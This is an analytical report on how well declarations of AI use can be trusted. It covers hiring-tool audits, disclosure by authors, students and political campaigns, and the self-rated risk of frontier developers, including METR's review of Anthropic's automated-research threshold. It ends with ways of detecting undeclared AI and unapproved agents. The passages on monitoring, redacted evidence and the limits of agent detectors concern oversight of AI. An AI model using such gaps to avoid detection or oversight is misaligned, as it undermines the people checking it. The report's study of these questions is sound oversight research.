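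| Dutch central government | Yes, the Court of Audit's survey | About 95% of reported systems missing, most of them not compulsory |

These cases don't show how many omissions came from ignorance, from a decision that the law didn't apply, or from refusal. The clearest single example is the ignorance found in the facial recognition survey. The evidence of refusal comes from auditors, who described clients that paid for a bias audit and then withheld it. Private employers most often say that the law doesn't apply to them, but a company with something to hide would also choose that explanation, because the law lets the company decide and outsiders can't check.

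Officials conducting a random audit of New York employers would have to examine the software and ask recruiters how they use the scores. Asking employers with undeclared tools for any memo they wrote about the law would help explain why they didn't declare them. An employer with no memo may never have heard of the law, while one whose memo argues for exemption has read the law's scope narrowly. An employer with an unpublished audit would find it hard to claim either that it didn't know about the law or that it thought it was exempt.

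The Dutch survey also relies on self-declaration, which such a check would avoid. Organisations reported the 433 systems themselves, to an auditor with a legal right to ask. If they forgot another 100, the share in the register would fall from about 5% to about 4%, which hardly changes the conclusion about the register. But an organisation that doesn't know which systems its staff are using will leave them out of both the register and its answers to the auditor.

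## Whether writers, workers and advertisers admit using AI

An organisation can fully declare its staff's AI use only if they admit to it. Researchers have compared what individuals disclose with other evidence of use, mostly in publishing and political advertising. Disclosure is often low, but many people who did not disclose their use had broken no rule.

### Researchers and their journals

Most journals require authors to disclose AI use. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 100 journals required this at submission. Many journals exempt grammar and spelling checks but not editing, and Matsubara (2026) complains in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that the criteria are unclear.

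*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which draws on 1.8 million articles, found that 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025 included a statement that their authors had used an AI tool on the text. These statements were concentrated at one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate AI declaration. The lack of a statement in other publishers' articles may therefore only mean that nobody asked for one.

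Disclosure is much more common at computer science conferences that have disclosure policies. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found statements about AI use in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. Some authors stated that they used no AI, so the rates of admitted use are a little lower.

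Many of the statements also contain little information. Authors did not declare that they took responsibility for the AI-assisted work in 98% of the statements at EMNLP and 77% of those at ICLR. They mostly disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code, although the 109 researchers whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought it more important to disclose help with research design. An author who mentions the polishing but omits an AI-generated hypothesis has made an accurate but incomplete declaration.

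Counting disclosure statements doesn't show how many authors used AI, so some researchers also run a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) did this for *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal with a disclosure policy. As of March 2025, the detector classified 11.2% of publications as containing AI text, but only a small number of papers acknowledged any. The American Association for Cancer Research reported a similar gap in 2025 for manuscripts submitted to its journals. Its detector flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024, and fewer than a quarter of the authors with flagged text had disclosed AI use, although the association required disclosure.

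Detectors miss some AI-written text and flag some human-written text. The detector used on *JAMA Network Open* papers flagged only 40% of those whose authors said they had used a language model. If it misses undisclosed use equally often, roughly a quarter of the journal's papers involved AI use.

*AI and the research assistant* (2026) shows that the disclosure rate depends heavily on how AI use is measured. Among economics working papers written after 2022, about one in eight papers flagged by a detector disclosed AI use, and about one in seven disclosing papers was flagged. So for every 100 papers that disclosed AI use, the detector flagged about 114, and only about 14 papers were in both groups. The disclosure rate is about 12% if only flagged papers count as using AI, but about 50% (100 of 200) if all flagged or disclosing papers count.

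Neither figure is the true rate, because both count the detector's false alarms as AI use, and the second also leaves out papers that used AI without showing either sign. The two groups overlap little because most of the economists who disclosed AI use had used it on data or code, which leaves no trace in the prose of an introduction.

### Students and employees

Universities often ask students to declare AI use with their coursework. King's Business School in London requires this declaration, but Chahna Gonsalves reported in 2024 that about three-quarters of the students surveyed there had not complied. Students reported their own AI use to a researcher, so the survey misses any who concealed it there too.

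Students seem more willing to admit using AI when they cannot be identified. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of students admitted in an anonymous survey that they had used AI to cheat. Only one of the 15 students invited to an interview accepted, although some of the others may only have wanted to save time.

Fear of punishment doesn't fully explain why people hide their AI use. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) interviewed 19 computing students, most of whom hid their use from classmates as well as instructors, for instance by closing tabs or dimming the screen. They felt guilty about hiding it but still didn't disclose it. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who used AI openly themselves. Classmates don't give grades, so these students probably cared about their reputation too. The sample is too small to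 give a reliable rate of concealment.

Whether employees must disclose AI use usually depends on their employer's policy, if there is one. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. The survey had no independent record of AI use to check these answers against, and it doesn't show how often employees hid their use or how many broke a rule by doing so.

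Even so, the result is a problem for companies that rely on polling staff to find out which AI they use. The American agency that had missed more than 1,000 facial recognition searches found them by asking its employees, who perhaps had no reason to hide them. But a recruiter who secretly pastes CVs into a chatbot has a reason to hide it, so the company could file a false declaration that its legal department sincerely believes.

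### Labels on platforms and campaign ads

YouTube and TikTok require users to label realistic AI-generated videos they upload. In 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested the platforms by posting more than 500 AI-generated images and videos, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%. The test measured how well platforms recognise AI content, not how often users label it themselves, which is hard to study from outside. When researchers writing for Brookings collected AI content from an earlier US election, they had to check each ad for a small grey line, because the ads' searchable data didn't include the labels.

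Political ads are easier to study because other groups already track them. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, had found 220 campaign videos for the US midterms made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of these videos didn't disclose the use of AI.

The true share of AI ads without a disclaimer is probably higher than the recorded share. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads through news reports, by searching for AI disclaimers and by watching for AI visuals, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). These methods easily find ads with a disclaimer but may miss subtle, unlabelled ones. In the group's September count of 164 ads, 69% had no disclaimer, and these made up 78% of the spending. Campaigns therefore spent about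 60% more on an average unlabelled ad than on a labelled one.

But the law didn't require a label on many of these ads. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that no federal law regulated such ads as of June. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with their own laws, most of which require disclaimers only in the 90 days before an election. For the 3 November election, that period began on 5 August, so an ad that ran only in early summer was often exempt unless a primary was close.

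State laws on AI in political ads typically exempt obvious satire, and some require a disclaimer only if the content is materially deceptive, according to MultiState. Under laws limited to deceptive content, a campaign that used AI to generate a handshake instead of buying stock footage would probably not have to disclose it. Courts have also blocked laws in California and Hawaii, though WashU Law's *Political Media* lists a separate California law that requires political committees to label AI ads.

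A disclosure bill in Texas never became law, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. The state instead bans deceptive deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, whether or not they are labeled. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign ran an ad there in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivers a fabricated monologue. The ad's legality would depend on when it ran and whether it was deceptive, and a label wouldn't settle either point.

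The clearest case of a possible violation is in New York. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, with AI-generated images of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The ad never mentions AI, although state law requires political communications to disclose AI use. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint in August. In Oregon, officials are investigating a former congressional candidate's AI videos under the state's disclosure law (OPB, 2026).

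Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 220 videos needed a label, so the 70% figure isn't a violation rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing where and when each video ran and whether a reasonable viewer would have believed it.

### Why people keep quiet

One reason is that people who admit to using AI lose trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which participants judged people or firms that either disclosed AI use or did not. The effects varied by task, as reported in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*:

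- Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its ads disclosed AI.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss. The researchers attribute the loss to legitimacy, meaning that people saw using AI as a less proper way to do the work. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

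Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use. That gives people a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely enough. If disclosure lowers trust by *d* and exposure lowers it by *e*, a person who cares only about average trust does better to stay silent when the chance of exposure is below *d*/*e*. For a designer who would lose 20 points by disclosing and 30 by being exposed (the 30 is invented), silence is better when that chance is below two-thirds.

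Later experiments qualify the finding, though no failed replication seems to have appeared. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures on news articles reduced trust, while one-line disclosures did not, though they did make readers check sources more. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe another 2026 experiment, on research abstracts, in which disclosure increased trust because readers who saw no disclosure began to speculate about who had written the text.

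The results may differ because of what people assume when AI use isn't mentioned. A designer who says nothing about AI benefits if clients assume a human did the work. That benefit shrinks once clients suspect everyone of using AI, so the trust penalty for disclosure could fade as AI becomes normal. The researchers say in their account for the University of Arizona that it's unclear whether this will happen.

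Campaigns have a similar reason to avoid labels. A 2024 New York University experiment suggested that an AI label could hurt the candidate who ran the ad (Marketplace, 2024). *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes a study by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, which found that a disclaimer increased mistrust even when the ad contained no AI. Political consultants have an interest in fewer labels, but the result is consistent with the other experiments.

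### Asking without asking

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people do something embarrassing without learning which of them do it. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 1,000 recruiters into two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week". The second group sees the same four plus "I used a chatbot to compare applicants without telling my manager". Each recruiter reports only how many of the statements are true.

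The estimated share of secret users is the second group's average minus the first's. If the second group averages 2.1 and the first averages 1.8, about 30% of recruiters secretly used a chatbot.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If answers have a standard deviation of about 1, the 95% interval around that 30% runs from roughly 18% to 42%. Asking all 1,000 recruiters directly would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, but it would count only those willing to admit using AI.

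*Hidden Topics* (2026), which adapts the method to language models, sets out its two assumptions: the added statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must report their totals truthfully. The second assumption can fail for a recruiter to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals the secret. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

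Hung Manh Nguyen and Daisaku Goto used list experiments with Vietnamese undergraduates in 2024 and estimated almost three times as much AI cheating as students admitted when asked directly. A cruder method is to ask people about their peers. In a 2025 study by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, about 60% of university students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Some of that gap probably comes from students concealing their own use, though they may also overestimate how much others use AI.

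### From individuals to companies

The disclosure rates don't carry over to companies. An author who admits to using a chatbot writes one sentence and perhaps loses some trust, whereas a vendor that declares a high-risk system may have to spend hundreds of thousands of euros on compliance. But a lie is harder for a company to hide than for a student, who can keep it secret alone. The company's engineers, sales staff and customers may all know what its hiring tool does, and its contracts and emails leave evidence.

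Asking everyone the same question is probably as useful with employers as it is with authors. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) announced in November 2026 that two medical journals now require an explicit AI statement in every published paper. Authors there can no longer avoid the question by staying silent. New York City could require every employer to state whether software scores its applicants, including employers that consider their tools exempt. Employers that had never checked would have to find out, and those that wanted to hide a tool would have to lie in writing.

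A list experiment can't identify a company that is breaking the law, because it gives only a rate for a group. But it could help estimate the share of New York employers that use a covered tool, which is still unknown. A researcher could survey recruiters anonymously, adding to the list a statement that software scores count for more than anything else in their hiring decisions. Large employers have more recruiters, so the researcher would have to weight the answers to get a share of employers. Recruiters who don't know how much the scores count would give unreliable answers even in an anonymous survey.

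## How frontier developers rate the risk of their own models

Very few companies can afford to train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so an overseer could list most of these frontier developers without a survey. But the overseer still relies on each developer to judge whether it or its model meets a legal threshold, usually an amount of computing or revenue. The overseer also relies on the developer to judge whether a model has reached a danger level in the developer's own safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it will respond to them.

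### The legal thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the systemic-risk class unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

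This is stricter than the Article 6(3) exemption, because the provider has to persuade an official first. The procedure still normally begins with the provider's own count of operations.

Three American states have similar laws, with higher thresholds.

| Law | Main threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
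| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
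| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require such audits. An auditor could check a developer's claims against its internal records, which a reader of its website can't do.

Revenue is the easiest of these thresholds to verify because accountants and tax offices already look at it, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions in investment and no product could train a very large model with almost no revenue. In California, the company would still have to report critical incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework.

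### Estimating training compute

When a developer publishes enough about a model, anyone can check which side of a compute threshold it falls on. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

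*C* ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well below California's.

If a developer keeps those numbers secret, an outsider has to estimate the compute from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed it achieves. Suppose press reports and satellite images suggest that a developer used 50,000 to 100,000 chips for 60 to 120 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 30% to 45% of that. The low guesses give 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations and the high ones 4.7 × 10²⁶, six times as many. (These inputs are invented.)

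The two results fall on opposite sides of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the model is probably above the threshold, but nobody outside the developer could prove it. The range of estimates is even wider for someone who doesn't know whether the developer used lower-precision arithmetic, which can double a chip's speed.

This hardly matters for the largest current models, which are probably far above both thresholds. It matters more for a smaller developer near a threshold, which also has some choice over the figure it reports. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models let providers choose how to estimate compute if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and be over the 10²⁵ threshold.

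### Danger levels the developer writes itself

The amount of compute used to train a model is a poor measure of what it can do. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But each large developer decides which capabilities would create such a risk and describes those thresholds in its own framework. Unlike a hiring-tool vendor under the EU AI Act, the developer therefore defines the risk classes itself, as well as choosing the one its model belongs in.

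Developers can also rewrite the rules they use to rate their own models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 was the third in ten weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Frequent changes make it hard to compare one rating with the next, though they may be sensible when models improve this quickly.

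Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which could leave less time to find and fix problems. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Meeting the threshold doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely, so an evaluator can agree with a developer about the risk but disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

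### Just under two

Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July and rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in this rating than in February because the models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products.

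In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

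The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to lean towards the lower side. But the statement omitted the doubt that an overseer would most want to know about. A reader would probably take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the remaining gap was larger than 0.03.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

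### What METR measured

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks from 12 August. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

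Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The main published evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

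The estimate fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations: the other analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier figures, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

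Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, shows how both figures could be right. Progress comes from more computing as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress might require methods to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The required speedup rises further as the easy ideas run out, so she arrives at roughly 10. Her calculation uses a very simple model to check whether the figures are consistent, and METR treated the polls as loose evidence.

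None of this quite settles whether Anthropic met its own threshold in August. METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared recent progress with the average over a period, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate were, hypothetically, 20% above METR's average, a speed-up of 1.9 would become about 1.6. Cotra still thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of METR's report, but a company that wanted to say it had not yet crossed the threshold could defend that too.

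### The redactions

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

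The redactions are easier to justify than most corporate secrecy. If AI-assisted research is dangerous because it speeds up AI development, publishing how to do it would increase the danger. But the redacted details are also commercially valuable, and a company with an embarrassing result could give the same reason for withholding it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa writes that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

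In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and a developer will want to redact more from a review by an evaluator who sees more confidential data.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. If officials kept the evidence secret, this would answer the company's stated concern about revealing it to competitors.

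### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to go public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In early November it amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had presumably seen METR's conclusions by then, because it had the right to redact them.

On 10 November, a second amendment said that Anthropic had determined that it met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's reason as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than observations of current models. A day earlier, the technical report on Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that the company didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report's is about a single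 model and the amendment's is about the direction of the company's research.

There is a good case for Anthropic's reasoning. The policy's wording is "observe or expect", so an expectation is enough. A warning threshold is also more useful if it leaves time to prepare, and a company that waited for certainty about a figure with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 might wait for years. Anthropic could have cited that range to keep reporting that the threshold had not been met.

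But relying on expectations also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that any current model had crossed it, or that its August statement had rated the risk too low. This may be what the company believes, but outsiders can't tell because the evidence most likely to show it is redacted.

A prospectus differs from a voluntary risk report because investors can sue over a material omission, which gives the company's lawyers a strong reason to mention a threshold it may be about to cross. (SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable ones made in good faith.) But investors might welcome the news that AI was doubling the pace of research, so the filing is weaker evidence of candour than an admission that could only hurt the company.

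### A correct rating with poor evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with that rating but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument ignored the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which became the main issue a few months later.

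METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic was preparing to revise the public report after the review.

The miscounted survey answer was a small error and doesn't look like an attempt to mislead. But METR lists the survey among the non-public evidence the report relied on, so a member of the public could hardly have found the error. An evaluator that checked only whether the final rating seemed right would also have missed it.

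### Whether developers keep their commitments

A risk rating matters only if the developer then does what its framework promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used only public disclosures to score 16 companies on the voluntary commitments those companies had made to the White House two years earlier. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

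Some of those zeros may belong to companies that have good security but don't describe it publicly, much like New York employers that don't publish their bias audits.

Developers can also disagree with their critics about when a promise applies. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Critics, including 60 British parliamentarians, said this broke a commitment Google had made at a summit in Seoul. Google had labelled the first release "experimental", much as a vendor might choose whether to label a tool's function "formatting" or "ranking".

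A company can also break a commitment without noticing. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for some uses from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious item in the report. Anthropic therefore wrongly believed that a safeguard was fully working when it published its February risk report. Like the federal agency that denied using facial recognition, a company can be wrong about its own systems, so even a sincere and carefully argued rating can rest on a false belief.

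### Publicity, competition and staff

Frontier developers work under more scrutiny than vendors of hiring software. The site ai.rud.is published a comparison with the February ratings within a day of the 186-page August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for disclosing alarming facts when it didn't have to, presuming that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

Publicity does little to test that presumption, because only an evaluator with the private version could check the public statement "not yet by a factor of 2" against the figure of 1.97. Publicity probably does more to deter developers from making claims that an employee or a later test could contradict.

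Competitors have the expertise to criticise a rating and something to gain from doing so. However, they can't see each other's unreleased models, and competition gives developers a reason to redact the evidence. It also gives them more reason to avoid a rating that might slow their research down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic argues in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to automate AI research. He also reads the company as unwilling to slow down alone. Competition probably makes ratings on this threshold less reliable.

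Staff are well placed to judge a developer's risk ratings. They see the internal models, and many joined partly because they worry about the risks. In July 2024, employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said that it hadn't cut corners on safety. SB 53 now protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, and Anthropic has its own policy for reporting breaches of its framework and protecting those who report them.

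But employees often hold shares in the company, and even well-informed ones can disagree. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. A whistleblower can expose a skipped test fairly easily, but would find it much harder to show that an estimate of 1.97 is dishonest when colleagues in the same office would defend 1.5.

METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, did more than any of these pressures to show where Anthropic's ratings were weak. Its review doesn't show how good other developers' ratings are. Anthropic chose to give METR access, and a developer with more to hide would have less reason to do so. This kind of review would also work less well on a developer that was trying to mislead the reviewers, because it relies on the company's own documents and interviews.

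## How undeclared AI can be found

An overseer looking for undeclared AI usually has no invitation like the one Anthropic gave METR, and often doesn't know which companies to ask. It can look for traces of AI in business records, software and system outputs, or rely on people who have seen the AI being used.

### Records that others keep

An employer that doesn't declare its hiring tool has usually still bought it from a vendor. Public bodies publish many of their contracts, so officials can search them for known AI products. Private purchases are harder to see, but if an employer advertises for a recruiter with experience of a particular screening product, that suggests it uses the product or plans to.

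A vendor's customer list is probably the most useful record. In hiring, the vendor often receives the applications, scores them with its models, and sends the employer a label of "recommend" or "do not recommend", according to Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*. The vendor then knows who uses the tool and on how many people. Data from a single vendor, Pymetrics, covered 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, according to Curry (2026), in *Stanford Study*. An authority with the power to demand customer lists could write to every customer that had not declared any AI use.

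Customer lists don't help find tools that an employer built itself. They also don't help much with general chatbots, because a list of OpenAI's customers wouldn't show which of them use its models to rank applicants. Purchase records don't show AI that a vendor adds in an update to software the employer bought years ago.

Privacy notices are easy to collect, and data protection law often requires companies to say who receives people's data, but the notices can leave out AI use. *What's on Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy policies of 25 popular mental health apps with what the apps did. Fourteen policies mentioned outside AI services, but only five named the supplier. Of the 11 that mentioned none, three belonged to apps whose main interface is an AI chatbot. A search of the policies alone would have missed those three, and possibly some of the other eight.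 *Investigating Artificial Intelligence Digital Sovereignty in Mobile Shopping Apps* (2026) found no mention of AI in the privacy policy or store listing of Konga, a Nigerian shopping app, although its software showed AI-driven personalisation.

Nobody seems to have measured how often searches of contracts, customer lists or job advertisements miss an AI system.

### Scanning the software

An app usually contains ready-made libraries as well as its developer's own code, and sometimes a model file. A dependency scan lists these parts and looks for ones associated with AI. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner that unpacks an Android app, extracts the names of its components and the web addresses it contacts, and discards those known to be unrelated to AI. A language model then identifies the AI components from the remaining names. When the researchers checked the output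 by hand, 97.3% of the components labelled as AI were AI, and the scanner had found 91.0% of the AI components.

They also ran the new scanner on 3,819 apps whose store descriptions suggested AI. It flagged 1,366 of them, while an older scanner with fixed rules flagged 603. They inspected 86 of the apps that only the new scanner had flagged and confirmed 83.

The new scanner found no AI in the remaining 2,453 apps that seemed to advertise it. Some of their developers may have exaggerated. Others may run the AI on their own servers, where a scan of the app can't find it, and some scramble the names in their code to protect it from copying. AI that runs on servers is a serious problem for scanning hiring software, since recruiters may use that software only through a web page.

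Network traffic can reveal some of what a scan misses. Georgiou and colleagues recorded which services each app contacted and found that Rocky, a coaching app, sent the text of every coaching message to an Amazon voice service that its policy didn't mention. But they could only observe connections made directly by the phone, so if an app sends a user's message to its developer, which passes it on to an AI company, the traffic looks like that of any other app.

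A company can also look for AI on its own computers. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested ways to find unapproved AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. They ran 12 agents and nine harmless programs. Three of the harmless programs behaved exactly like agents but contacted an ordinary service instead of an AI one. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged all three, as well as a routine software installation, so only about 70% of the rules' flags were correct.

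Their own detector also checks which service a program is talking to. It found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the nine harmless programs. With so few harmless programs tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as a third. The researchers also scanned most agents seconds after starting them, which is about the best time to detect one. When they scanned an intermittently connected agent at 40 random moments, they found it 15 times.

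The detector never reads content, so it can't tell whether an agent was ranking applicants or booking meeting rooms.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI product, such as its models, training data and licences. If a vendor supplied one with its HR software, an employer could learn that the product contained a language model without scanning it. Standard formats exist, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few organisations use them, partly because the tools are immature and keeping the lists up to date takes manual work.

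The lists can also be very incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated them automatically for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no list scored above 69. All of them had the required basic structure, but only 39% listed any datasets, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% had a safety risk assessment. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text in it.

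None of the almost 98,000 lists stated an intended use, which is what an official applying the EU AI Act would most want to know. This is probably due more to the generator than to the people who published the models. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear.

A bill of materials is still the vendor's own declaration. It helps customers who don't know what they have bought, but a vendor that wants to hide a component can leave it out.

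### Examining the output

Text detectors have the best-measured error rates of these methods, and the leading ones now rarely mistake human writing for AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran one of them, Pangram 4, on 20,100 control pages that should have contained practically no AI text, and the detector flagged two. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or its competitor GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, although a sample of 200 can't rule out an error rate of 1.5%. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the best closed general-purpose models now match trained detectors and have almost no false positives, though their false positive rate rises on newer text.

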